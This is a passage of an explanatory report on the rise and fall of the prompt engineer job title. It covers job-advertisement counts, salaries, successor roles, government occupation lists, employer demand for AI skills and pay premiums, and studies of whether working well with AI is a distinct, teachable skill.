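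In March 2023, Bloomberg reported that a prompt engineering job could pay $335,000 a year. In May, the World Economic Forum named prompt engineering the top new job of the year. By August, CFO Brew's *So long, prompt engineers* (2023) was already calling the skill outdated, though The Star's *A year after ChatGPT, everybody still wants prompt engineers* (2023) repeated the $335,000 figure in December.

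Searches for prompt engineer jobs on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to a peak of 144 per million in April, then settled at 20 to 30, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of Salesforce software. Even at the peak, only about one search in 7,000 was for this job.

Employers' demand for prompt engineers grew from a very low level. In May 2024, the job advertisement analysis company Lightcast told SHRM, an American human resources association, that demand for the title had risen fivefold in a year. Mehta reported for Reuters that generative AI jobs of every kind made up 204 of every million US postings on Indeed in May 2023. If a tenth of those had been for prompt engineers, a fivefold rise would have increased their number from about 20 postings per million to about 100, or one in 10,000.

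According to Salesforce Ben, a 2023 McKinsey survey found that 7% of organisations adopting AI had already hired prompt engineers. That is hard to reconcile with so few job advertisements, unless companies were counting developers who wrote prompts as part of a wider job.

Far more people studied prompt engineering than employers advertised for. By May 2024, over 240,000 people had enrolled in Vanderbilt University's online course on the subject. In all of 2024, fewer than 6,300 US job advertisements even mentioned prompt engineering as a skill, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025). Many of the students presumably wanted to use it in the jobs they already had, but those hoping for a new career were unlikely to find one.

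### "Basically obsolete"

In late April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* called the prompt engineer's job "basically obsolete". Crouse (2025) reported in *Forget Prompt Engineering* that companies were instead hiring other AI specialists and training existing staff to use AI tools.

A Microsoft survey asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering for the next 12 to 18 months, and prompt engineer came second from last. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* compared demand for prompt engineers to demand for zeppelin pilots. But the survey's ranking doesn't show how many companies planned to hire one, and the result suited Microsoft's business, since it sells AI assistants to people with no special training.

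Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, told Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, that prompt engineering was a good skill to have but "not an entire title". Davis (2025), in *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI*, found about 3,000 postings on Indeed with the term in the title or description, but most of them were probably for other jobs.

Demand for the skill kept growing after the job title stalled. edX, a provider of online courses, counted 3,778 job advertisements in Lightcast's data that listed prompt engineering in the 30 days to 8 August 2025, 227% more than a year earlier. That growth rate is uncertain, because the same table shows mentions of ChatGPT rising by 260%, while Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that they fell between 2024 and 2025. Demand also started from a low base, as Lightcast's figures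 imply that only about one in 5,000 US advertisements mentioned the skill in 2024.

The title "prompt engineer" remained rare in 2026. In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney counted over 86,000 advertisements in 2025 that asked for skills with AI agents. Most were for types of engineering jobs that companies already had, and titles such as "prompt engineer" or "AI orchestrator" were exceptions.

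### Where the title survives, and what it pays

Some employers still use the title. They include Anthropic, Mastek and the British government programme mentioned earlier.

In France, the recruitment firm Silkhom included prompt engineers in a 2026 salary survey based on permanent hires. Programmez!'s *Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026) lists average salaries for 12 of the survey's 26 jobs. Prompt engineers earned the least of the 12, at €49,700, compared with €60,600 for AI engineers and €85,400 for people who keep language models running in products. The magazine had thought the prompt engineer job was gone, and still considers prompting a skill that developers and other employees should have. The survey shows that some French companies hire prompt engineers, but the average salary doesn't show how many.

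American salary figures for prompt engineers differ widely. Turkovic (2026) collects several of them in *The AI Job Title Reference Guide 2026*, published on a personal blog, and describes the job title as declining.

| Origin of the figure | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg, March 2023 | up to $335,000 |
| ZipRecruiter, May 2024 | average $62,977, top tenth from $88,000 |
| Glassdoor, in Turkovic's guide | median $129,461 |
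| Levels.fyi, in Turkovic's guide | $83,200 to $230,000 |
| Silkhom, France, 2026 | average €49,700 |

The best-known figure, $335,000, was the top of the market, and ZipRecruiter's average is less than a fifth of it. Turkovic suggests that ZipRecruiter's lower numbers include jobs that involve no engineering. That seems likely, because ZipRecruiter's economist told SHRM that prompt engineers needed scarce technical skills, including Python, and people with those skills could usually earn more than $63,000. An average across such different jobs is a poor guide to what any one of them will pay.

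### Who does the work now?

Several other jobs have taken over parts of the prompt engineer's work. At the energy company, they might divide the complaints tool like this.

| Role | Part of the prompt engineer's work | What else the role requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI engineer | Writes the prompts inside the tool | Programming, connecting the model to payment records, controlling costs |
| Conversation designer | Decides how the tool speaks to an angry customer | Interface design, research with users |
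| Evaluation specialist | Builds the test set and measures failures | Statistics, designing tests that reveal rare mistakes |
| Data annotator | Labels past complaints and corrects replies | Consistency, often knowledge of the subject |
| AI trainer | Improves the model's answers using examples and feedback | Data preparation, some system maintenance |
| AI product owner | Decides what counts as a good letter | Budgets, priorities, responsibility for the result |
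| Forward-deployed engineer | Turns a customer's vague request into a precise task | Building software at the customer's own offices |

LinkedIn carried 639,000 US advertisements for AI-related jobs between 2023 and 2025, including 75,000 for AI engineers, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. Vu and Oppenlaender's one-day count on the same site found 72 for prompt engineers. Even if 72 new advertisements for prompt engineers had appeared every month for three years, the total would be about 2,600, compared with 75,000 for AI engineers.

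In *The tech skills AI engineers need*, Wheeler (2026) describes what he looks for when hiring AI engineers at Gainwell, a healthcare technology company. Applicants should know how system prompts work, but most of his list concerns the software around the model. To help a nurse check a medical bill against a 500-page record, for example, an engineer has to decide whether to give the model the whole record or split it up, whether to remove personal details first, and how to tell if the results are accurate. Wheeler still wants applicants to know basic Python, although he says agents can write practically all of the code.

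Forward-deployed engineers work directly with a company's customers. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* reports that Indeed had about 19 times as many postings for them in January 2026 as a year earlier. Like the fivefold rise for prompt engineers, this is a relative increase, and we can't tell how many jobs it represents without the starting number. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports 1.3 million new roles, but that total also includes AI engineers and data annotators, whose work and pay can be very different.

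Annotators with subject knowledge can earn more. A Shanghai recruiter quoted in Yicai Global's *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment* said that trained annotators of chemical data can earn 13,000 yuan ($1,800) a month, 50% more than they had expected. In the United States and Europe, companies hire language specialists and other experts to write or review training data, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

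These jobs overlap. Indeed's guide for employers separates the "personality designer", who makes an AI tool more engaging, from the "AI experience designer", who uses AI to predict what users will do, but it recommends people with a background in interface design for both. PYMNTS cites a guide for technology chiefs which found that many AI titles describe the same three activities: building products, training models and running the infrastructure. A small company might give one engineer most of the jobs in the table.

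### Do governments recognise these jobs?

Official US employment statistics based on the government's Standard Occupational Classification can't yet count prompt engineers or AI engineers separately, because the current version dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. O*NET, the government's database of what each occupation involves, is based on the same classification. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the government plans to settle the next version in 2027 and start using it in 2028.

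The European Union updated its classification, ESCO, in December 2025, but the European Commission's *ESCO v1.2.1* (2025) explains that minor updates like this one improve existing entries without adding or removing any. AIODP, a European AI platform, presents the findings of a skills project that called prompt engineer an emerging role requiring "urgent attention". The project's results are supposed to inform ESCO, so the title could gain official support in Europe after most employers have lost interest in it.

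China updates its list of occupations more often. It recognised AI trainers in 2020, and nearly 11,000 people earned a certificate for the job in Shanghai in 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). In July 2024, the labour ministry added a job that translates roughly as "generative AI system application operator", Global Times reported. The official description lists seven tasks, including designing systems, labelling data and helping users, but doesn't mention prompts.

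Prompts are nevertheless a large part of a skills contest for this occupation. In the Shenzhen Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *深圳市第十六届职工技术创新运动会暨2026年深圳技能大赛* (2026), prompt engineering makes up 25% of the theory marks and 30% of the practical marks, or 28.5% of the combined result. Contestants write a system prompt for a coffee brand's assistant, which must, among other things, turn an angry message about a spilled drink into a refund request that software can process.

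The marking scheme gives 18 of the 30 practical marks for submitting a prompt with certain parts, including a role, an identity and an output format. It gives no marks for testing the prompt on complaints the contestants haven't seen, so they can score well without showing that the prompt is reliable. An expert role may even make a model less accurate.

China has since recognised narrower kinds of work. It added generative AI systems testing in May 2025 (Xinhua, *China recognizes 17 new professions*, 2025) and AI agent development in September 2026 (Xinhua, *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles*, 2026). The government's July plan had treated agent development as a specialty within an existing occupation (Xinhua, *China set to unveil 12 new occupations*, 2026).

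American agencies use their lists mainly to count workers, while China's ministry also uses its list to guide training and create employment. Recognition in China therefore shows that the government wants people to learn the work, but it doesn't prove that many employers are hiring.

### Why did the job stay so small?

A common explanation is that models improved. In 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that people wouldn't be doing prompt engineering in five years, because they could just tell a computer what they wanted. Fore also attributes the fall in searches on Indeed to better models, saying that newer tools understand users better and can ask them questions.

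The timing doesn't fit very well, because searches peaked in April 2023, only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, and models that reason before answering didn't appear until late 2024. The early fall looks more like fading curiosity after a burst of publicity. Searches for AI jobs in general kept growing, and by early 2026 they were 11 times their November 2022 level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job seeker searches for AI roles have grown* (2026).

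Better models may still have stopped employers from creating many of these jobs. Suppose n clerks each spend h hours a week writing prompts, and a specialist could save them a share s of that time. If everyone earns the same, a full-time specialist on a 40-hour week pays off when

nhs > 40.

If each clerk spends three hours a week on prompts and a specialist saves a quarter of that time, a company needs at least 54 clerks to justify hiring the specialist. If models that are easier to prompt reduce the saving to a tenth, it needs 134. The saving also shrinks as clerks learn to write better prompts. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the letters, which could be worth more than the time saved.

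Software that writes prompts probably mattered less at first, because the job title was already rare when GEPA appeared. It could reduce demand for specialists from now on, because it lets one person maintain more prompts.

The small number of job advertisements explains most of the apparent collapse. A few unusual salaries and a fivefold rise from a low starting point made the occupation look much bigger than it was. The success of the AI engineer suggests why the occupation didn't grow as AI spread. If an AI system issues wrong refunds because a payment record is confusing, an AI engineer can fix the record as well as the prompt, but a person who can only change the prompt has to ask someone else to fix the record.

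### When does a skill become an occupation?

New job titles often last. In *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller traced new job titles in US census records over eight decades and found that most people now work in job specialties introduced since 1940. New specialties tended to appear where technology complemented what an occupation produced, or where demand for its work grew. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011), Jeffrey Lin found that new kinds of work were more likely to appear in places with many graduates and a variety of industries. A new occupation can therefore be well established in a few cities but still look negligible in national counts.

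Hatton and Lowney describe two ways a new skill can develop. Social media was a skill within marketing before "social media manager" became an occupation. Email also changed office work, but almost everyone learned to use it, so nobody became an "email writer". Running a company's social media accounts can fill a working week because they need new posts and replies every day. Writing an email or a prompt is usually a small part of another task.

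Professional database searchers offer a closer comparison. In the 1970s and 1980s, a scientist who wanted to search a service such as Dialog often asked a trained librarian to do it. The search commands were hard to learn and the service charged for time online, so a clumsy search could be expensive. Simpler software and then the web let scientists do most searches themselves. Librarians still design searches for systematic reviews in medicine, where missing a few studies could change the conclusion.

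Prompting needed an intermediary less from the start. A clerk can write a bad prompt, see the draft and try again within a minute at almost no cost. Using a prompt to produce thousands of letters that nobody reads before they are sent is closer to the systematic review. Specialists are easier to justify for that kind of work, though employers may want them to spend more time on testing than on wording. Employers may also call them evaluation specialists or AI engineers.

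## Which AI skills do employers now ask of other workers, and do they pay for them?

Employers rarely ask for AI skills when hiring clerks. In Lightcast's *Beyond The Buzz* (2025), an analysis of US job advertisements, 0.56% of the 2024 advertisements for clerical and administrative jobs mentioned any AI skill. Of those, only 6% mentioned a generative AI skill, or about one in 3,000 of all clerical and administrative advertisements.

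Employers in other fields ask for AI skills more often, and the numbers have grown since. The table shows the share of job advertisements that mentioned AI. Indeed Hiring Lab produced the figures in the second and third columns, and The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges* reported the British figures.

| Field | Lightcast, US, 2024 | Indeed, US, December 2025 | Indeed, UK, June 2026 |
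|---|---|---|---|
| Data and analytics | – | 45% | 48.8% |
| Software and IT | 14.0% | 20% or more | 30.7% to 46.7% |
| Marketing | 8.1% | 14.9% | 26.2% |
| Human resources | 2.0% | 8.8% | – |
| Finance, banking or accounting | 1.3% | 6% | 16.9% |
| All advertisements | – | 4.2% | 9.4% |

In Britain, fewer than 1% of advertisements for care workers, cleaners and drivers mentioned AI.

### Why the counts differ

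The columns differ in the dates and countries they cover and in the words counted. At the start of 2025, Indeed found AI terms in 4.4% of US advertisements for human resources jobs, more than twice Lightcast's figure for 2024. For marketing jobs, the two figures were nearly the same.

Lightcast looks for more than 300 skills, including robotics and autonomous driving. In transport, 40% of the advertisements it counts as AI jobs mention autonomous driving, which has nothing to do with writing prompts. Indeed's keywords include "machine learning" and "data science" as well as "ChatGPT", so a statistician's job can count even if the statistician never uses a chatbot. The British figure also covers related tools and software, which may partly explain why it is more than double the American one.

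All these searches also count advertisements that mention AI only to describe the company, and miss jobs that involve AI if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Just over half of US employees use AI at work at least occasionally, more than ten times the share of advertisements that mention it.

The share of job advertisements that mention AI can rise because other hiring falls. On an index that Indeed uses to track hiring, British marketing advertisements that mentioned AI reached 341, while all marketing advertisements dropped to 52. If both started at 100, the number mentioning AI rose to 3.4 times its starting level and their share to 6.6 times. In the United States, the share hit a record at the end of 2025, although the number of advertisements mentioning AI was still below its peak in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

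A narrower search can even show a decline. In *Navigating AI-Driven Skill Change*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew on about 15.3 million job advertisements from Singapore and the United States, published between 2020 and 2025. They studied seven jobs in finance and manufacturing, for which the listed counts add up to about 541,000 advertisements, and searched only for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In Singapore, these terms appeared in about 42% of advertisements for data analysts and 18% of those for software developers, but in less than 6% for most manufacturing and engineering jobs. For several jobs, including risk manager, employers mentioned the terms less often after 2022 than before.

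Lee and colleagues suggest that AI has become part of ordinary workplace tools, so employers no longer need to mention it. Employers may also have started writing "generative AI" or "Copilot" instead, which this search would miss. Singapore's employers also began listing fewer skills of every kind, with about three fewer per advertisement for data analysts, which alone would tend to reduce mentions of AI. The study is therefore weak evidence about generative AI skills, even for the jobs where AI is most common.

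Demand for AI skills has spread beyond technology jobs. AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026) takes its figure from a Singapore government agency that examined over 300,000 advertisements a year. In the United States, Lightcast found that 51% of advertisements asking for AI skills in 2024 were outside technology, but by its counts the share was only about 37% for generative AI skills alone.

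### Is demand moving beyond basic prompting?

In October 2026, the Israeli news site Walla ran the headline "Everyone learned to write prompts. Now employers already want something else." The article reported Workday's finding that requests for basic AI skills in job advertisements had fallen by 25% within months, while demand for people who can really work with AI had jumped. The finding appears to come from the Global Workforce Report that Workday (2026) had released the day before. Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, so it gains when employers rethink their workforce.

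Workday's *3 Takeaways For Your Workforce Planning* describes related findings as "early, directional signals" from job advertisements in four industries. Workday warns that hiring for AI literacy can jump when a company gets a new budget and then fade over the following quarters. If that caused the fall, the next round of budgets could reverse it.

Even a permanent fall could mean either that employers no longer value basic prompting or that they now take it for granted, as they do the ability to send an email.

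Other companies' figures mostly show growth. According to CIO Dive, LinkedIn found early in 2026 that job advertisements requiring AI literacy had risen by more than 70% in a year. It also found growing interest in prompt engineering, though that interest could come from workers as well as employers. LinkedIn's figures predate the fall that Workday found, so both could be right.

*Show your work(flow)*, from Dynamic Business, reports more recent Australian data from the job site SEEK. In September 2026, mentions of AI agents were up 199% on a year earlier, and mentions of generative AI were up 31%. Mentions of prompt engineering rose 150%, although the period for that figure is unclear. Employers also named particular products more often, with mentions of Claude up 274% in one quarter.

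Employment Hero, another company with a job platform in Australia, recorded a 608% rise in AI-related advertisements over a year, but they still made up only 1.1% of its new listings. If its total number of listings stayed the same, their share was about 0.16% a year earlier.

Some of the growth is in specialist work that few clerks could move into. HCAMag's *AI hiring surge forces employers to rethink workforce plans* cites figures from DataCamp, a training company, showing that advertisements for AI engineers rose 255% in a year. New skills don't seem to be replacing old ones in such jobs. Nordqvist's *AI job skills are expanding alongside demand for technical expertise* (2026) describes doctoral research by Nurlan Musazade at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, which found employers asking for programming and data skills as well as newer AI skills.

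The Australian figures partly support Workday's account, because mentions of agents grew much faster than mentions of generative AI in general. But they contain no evidence that employers have stopped asking for prompting. Of these counts, only Workday's shows a fall in basic AI skills, and it covers too short a period to establish a trend.

### The skills employers ask for alongside AI

Eight of the ten most common skills in Lightcast's AI advertisements are not AI skills. Communication tops the list, which also includes leadership, writing, customer service and problem-solving. Employers ask for these human skills in most other jobs too. Indeed found communication skills in 42% of all advertisements, according to Whiteboard Advisors. Although Lightcast concludes that human skills matter more in AI jobs, research is the only skill on the list that it singles out as more common in AI advertisements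 than elsewhere.

Changes over time are more informative. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report on the US labour market (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), found that demand for "AI fluency" was 11 times its 2022 level. Demand for adaptability had risen fivefold, and demand for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn had tripled. Demand for these skills rose alongside demand for AI skills, but that doesn't show that AI caused the increase. "Adaptability", like "collaboration", is also easy to add to a job advertisement, so more mentions may not mean that employers need it more.

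Webindia123's *AI literacy emerges as top workplace skill* (2026) reports a World Economic Forum survey in which 82% of employers expected demand for AI literacy to rise by 2032, along with demand for creative thinking, resilience and analytical ability. Employers' expectations of prompt engineers in 2023 are a reason to be cautious about such forecasts.

The evidence on subject knowledge comes mainly from what clients buy. *In-Demand Skills 2026* (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026) analysed what US clients paid freelancers on Upwork during 2025. The skills that earned the most, including web development, data analytics and graphic design, were much the same as the year before. The fastest growth was in AI versions of familiar work. AI video editing, for example, rose 329%, and it still requires the worker to know how to edit a video.

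Employers also seem to want workers who can interpret AI output and spot bad data, according to Axios' *The dimming job market's bright spot*.

### Why a higher advertised salary isn't the reward for learning

Lightcast found that job advertisements listing at least one AI skill offered salaries 28% higher than those listing none, a difference of about $18,000 a year. For advertisements listing two or more, the difference was 43%. Lightcast later restates the first finding as "Workers with AI skills earn 28% more" and tells employers that the first AI skill brings an immediate return. But advertised salaries are not the same as workers' actual pay, and the jobs that ask for AI skills are very different from those that don't.

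Suppose office jobs pay $60,000 and technology jobs pay $100,000, whether or not they involve AI. If half of the advertisements that mention AI are for technology jobs and the rest are for office jobs, their average salary is $80,000. If one in 20 of the other advertisements is for a technology job, their average salary is $62,000. The average salary is then 29% higher in the advertisements that mention AI, even though no employer in this example pays extra for AI skills.

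In Lightcast's data, technology jobs made up 49% of the AI advertisements, so some of the 28% almost certainly arises this way. Lightcast also found higher salaries when it compared jobs within the same field, with some of the largest differences in customer support and sales. That comparison is fairer, but a customer support advertisement that mentions AI may be for the manager who runs the chatbot, or from a software company that pays all its staff well.

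In marketing and in science, job advertisements that listed one AI skill offered higher pay than those that listed two or more, which would be odd if employers were paying for the skills. Lightcast suggests this may be because the samples were small and senior jobs often list only one AI skill. If so, part of the pay difference reflects seniority.

The pay gap is smaller when the jobs compared are more similar. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone cite research by Bone and colleagues that puts it at about 20% for comparable positions. In Chin and colleagues' study of Upwork, the gap in hourly rates was only about 1.5%. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers' total earnings from skills with AI in the name rose 109% in 2025, compared with 23% for other fast-growing skills. But total earnings also rise when more people do the work, so the increase doesn't show that anyone earned more per hour.

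Axios cites data showing that salaries for machine learning engineers rose 53% in 15 months, while those for software engineers rose 4%. Machine learning engineers are specialists who build and train models, which takes years to learn, so their raises don't show what a clerk would gain from a course on prompting.

Hale (2026), in *'That is the wrong model for the AI era'*, reports that employers now expect basic AI skills from all workers and that most would pay a premium. Both are unlikely to stay true for long, because an employer has little reason to pay one applicant extra for writing a decent prompt if every applicant can do it.

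### Do AI skills help someone get an interview?

An experiment can hold the job and the applicant constant. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, most of them in Britain and the United States, and asked which applicant in each pair they would interview. The participants made 22,195 choices in all, for jobs as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer.

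The researchers randomly varied whether a CV included AI skills. For an office assistant, these included AI-powered scheduling, automated reports and prompt engineering for office tasks. Some CVs only listed the skills, while others also had a certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university.

Overall, AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Against an otherwise equal applicant without AI skills, an office assistant who had them was chosen about 55% to 60% of the time, and a software engineer about 60% to 71%. Graphic designers who listed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing. Of the recruiters who assessed designers, 44% expressed negative views of AI skills, compared with 25% of those who assessed office assistants.

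AI skills also made up for some disadvantages. An office assistant of about 60 had roughly a 35% chance of being chosen for an interview over a 32-year-old with similar experience, but an AI certificate from a company or university raised that to around 50%. For office assistants without a degree, a university certificate in AI raised the chance of an interview by as much as 25 percentage points.

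The figures from Stephany and colleagues don't support their claim that that certificate is significantly better than just listing the skills. In their statistical model, the certificate has an effect of 1.02 and listing the skills has an effect of 0.93, each with a standard error of 0.14, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The LinkedIn certificate had a smaller effect than either for the same group, at 0.59. A clerk who already has the skills can therefore list them on a CV without paying for a course.

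The advantage would shrink if every applicant listed AI skills. These applicants were competing with someone who had none on their CV, and two otherwise equal applicants who both listed them would each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The AI skills also came with supporting phrases in the job histories, so recruiters may partly have rewarded a fuller CV. The recruiters also didn't have to hire or pay anyone. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the research.

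Still, the experiment is better evidence than the salary figures because it assigned AI skills to applicants at random. It shows that recruiters prefer applicants with these skills, but it doesn't show that workers who have them do the job better or earn more. To find out whether learning them raises pay, a study would need to follow workers for several years and compare those who were offered training with similar colleagues who weren't.

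### How can an employer tell who has the skills?

Anyone can write "prompt engineering" on a CV. Axios cites data from the hiring platform Greenhouse in which 32% of job seekers had claimed AI skills they didn't have. Greenhouse has an interest in this finding because it sells hiring software, but the problem is plausible, since a chatbot can write the CV. The World Economic Forum advises employers to verify what applicants can do. Some employers are falling back on personal recommendations because applications have become so hard to tell apart, according to the Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026). Recommendations help applicants who have contacts, but the employer learns little from them about how well an applicant uses AI.

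Employers can assess AI skills more directly by watching applicants work. In 2025, the design software company Canva announced that it expected engineering applicants to use AI tools in technical interviews. It made the interview problems more complex and less clearly defined to account for this.

The energy company could run a similar half-hour test by giving each applicant a complaint, a payment record, the refund policy and a chatbot, and asking for a letter. This would show whether applicants supply the right documents and state the exception that applies. Marking the prompt for its parts, as the Shenzhen skills contest does, would not show whether the letter was correct.

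To test how well applicants check work, the company could add some finished drafts with errors planted in them. One error per test isn't enough, because someone who catches 44% of errors, like the experts who checked the teaching ratings, would pass 44% of the time. With three errors, that person would find them all only about 9% of the time, while someone who catches 90% of errors would do so 73% of the time. The test also needs some correct drafts, or an applicant could get full marks by rejecting everything.

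### What workers study and what employers advertise

Workers seem much keener to learn AI skills than employers are to advertise for them. "The Future-Proofing Instinct", a report by Indeed and the online course seller Udemy, found that AI made up 67.5% of employees' efforts to learn new skills but appeared in only 4% of job advertisements. The report covers Australia, India, Britain and the United States from September 2023 to September 2025, according to *Employees Dedicate 67.5% of Upskilling to AI*.

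The two percentages measure different things. HCAMag's *Despite worker upskilling, few employers hiring for AI skills* reports that Udemy looked for the skills that had grown most in popularity among its business customers' staff. So the 67.5% seems to describe what was growing, not how people spent all their study time. The 4% is a share of all advertisements, including those for cleaners and drivers, who are probably much rarer among Udemy's users.

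The figures for technology jobs are closer to a like-for-like comparison. AI accounted for 95% of new learning in these jobs but only 17.5% of the fastest-growing skills in advertisements. Employers were catching up, though. In the United States, the share of technology job advertisements that mentioned AI skills rose from 5.8% to 21.9% in two years. In manufacturing, AI made up 60% of new learning but none of the top skills that employers advertised for.

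The report also found that employers often asked for communication, critical thinking and leadership, none of which were among Udemy's fastest-growing topics. By contrast, Coursera's *Job Skills Report* (2026) found that enrolments in critical thinking courses rose by 120% on average in the fields it analysed, though enrolments in generative AI courses rose by 234%. Both companies sell courses, and enrolling in one doesn't mean finishing it.

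Employers pay for much of this learning, although Udemy and Indeed present the gap as a mismatch between workers and employers. Udemy's figures come from companies that buy courses for their staff, while Indeed's come from advertisements for people those companies want to hire. If the energy company wants its clerks to use AI, it can train the forty it already has, which would add to Udemy's figure without changing Indeed's.

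## Is working well with AI a skill of its own, and can it be taught?

If the energy company trains its forty clerks, it has to decide what to teach them. Suppose two clerks use the same model on similar complaints, and one regularly gets better letters. She may know the refund policy better, write more clearly or be quicker at office work in general. If the difference is her knowledge of the policy, a course on the policy might help her colleague more than a course on AI.

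To find out whether a separate skill exists, researchers have to measure the same people with AI and without it. If the ranking stays the same, general ability or subject knowledge is probably enough to explain who does well with AI. If the ranking changes, the change may be luck, so researchers have to check whether the people who did unexpectedly well with AI do so again on different tasks, ideally with a different model. Even then, the "AI skill" may be something familiar, such as explaining things clearly, that people didn't need when they worked alone.

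### The same people with and without AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and nine more with a chatbot. Chang and colleagues, who had collected the data, randomly gave people either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B and paid them ten cents for each correct answer.

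Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the person's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. In this analysis, each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. Each question also has two difficulties, so people who happened to get easy questions don't look more skilled.

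People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. Working with Llama raised that by an estimated 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised it by an estimated 24. Copying Llama's answers can't explain the gain from using it, because Llama scored only 39% by itself. People also improved on questions that the model couldn't solve alone.

Assuming that each person has two abilities, one without AI and one with it, predicted the answers clearly better than assuming a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so ability without AI accounted for only about 12% of the differences in ability with AI. Among people who had answered six questions alone, which measures their ability more precisely, the correlation was 0.64, or about 41%. The second figure probably deserves more weight, because three questions are too few to measure anyone's ability well,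 but it still leaves more than half of the differences unexplained.

Skill at answering the questions alone also mattered less when people had AI. One extra unit of this solo ability multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 without AI and by about 1.6 with it. The standard deviation in skill, which is closer to what most people mean by a gap, fell by about 35% with AI. Riedl and Weidmann write that the skill gap shrank by roughly 59%, which is the fall in the variance. Some of the narrowing happened because people who already got most questions right had little room to improve.

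### Guessing what the model knows

Riedl and Weidmann think part of the remaining difference comes from theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. A clerk uses something like it when she realises that the model has no access to the customer's account and pastes in the payment record. The researchers had language models rate each user's prompts for signs of this ability. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the link between the ratings and how well people did without AI was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When someone showed more signs of it than usual on a question, the model's response to that question tended to be better. Long experience with chatbots can't easily explain that, since a person's experience hardly changes from one question to the next.

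The link is weak, though. The ratings correlated at 0.22 with the part of people's ability with AI that their ability working alone didn't predict, so they explain about 5% of the variation in it. Human raters who judged 120 of the conversations agreed poorly about what they were looking for. A prompt that takes account of what the model needs also usually contains more information, which would help whether or not the writer had imagined the model's point of view. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they can't separate the two effects.

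Writing ability also remains a possible explanation. Prompts in more complex prose got better responses, while spelling mistakes and concrete wording made little difference.

Some of what looks like skill could also be a habit of accepting answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Those who received advice also differed widely in how readily they accepted it, so a trusting person would look skilled with a good model and unskilled with a bad one. This matters less for the chatbot data, where people who did well on questions the model could solve also tended to do well on those it couldn't. But an employer who tests applicants only on tasks the model gets right will learn very little about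 them.

Each participant used only one model, so the data can't show whether the people who did well with Llama would also have done well with GPT-4o.

### Leading agents and leading people

Directing AI agents looks like management, and *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether the same people are good at both. In the study, 249 participants led teams of people and teams of AI agents through "hidden profile" tasks, in which each team member has different information and the team needs all of it (Orrell and Colard, 2025, *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World*). At the energy company, one member might know about a double payment and another that the customer owns two properties.

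*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Deming, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between how much leaders contributed to human groups and how well they scored when leading AI agents. The researchers estimated each leader's contribution by repeatedly assigning leaders to new groups at random, so that differences in followers' ability would tend to even out. Good leaders of either kind of team asked more questions and took more turns in the conversation. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning and social intelligence, so general ability explains part of their success.

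A correlation of 0.81 is much higher than the one Riedl and Weidmann found between how well people work alone and how well they work with AI. The difference would make sense if working with AI draws on the skills people use with colleagues. If so, the company already has some idea of which clerks will direct agents well, because it has seen them run meetings.

However, the agents in this experiment stood in for human teammates on the same kind of puzzle, which makes a high correlation more likely. NBER's *Leadership Skills* explains that the usual way to measure leadership, watching people lead many groups, is complex and expensive, and the experiment was meant to do it more cheaply. By contrast, an agent that searches payment records may not hold back a fact until someone asks the right question. It needs precise instructions and limits, and someone who is good at getting people to share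 what they know may be careless about both.

### Do experienced users get better results?

If working with AI is a skill, people should improve with practice. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up for its Claude models at least six months earlier with newer users. It used Claude itself to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

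The experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They may have brought easier tasks, but the difference was still about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use. Experienced users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude and less likely to hand over the work with a single instruction.

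Anthropic points out that early users may have been different from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. Suppose, for example, that 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed 60% of the time and half 80%, for an average of 70%. If 30 of the weaker users and five of the stronger ones leave within six months, the average among those who remain is nearly 74%, although nobody has improved. That increase is about the size of the difference Anthropic found.

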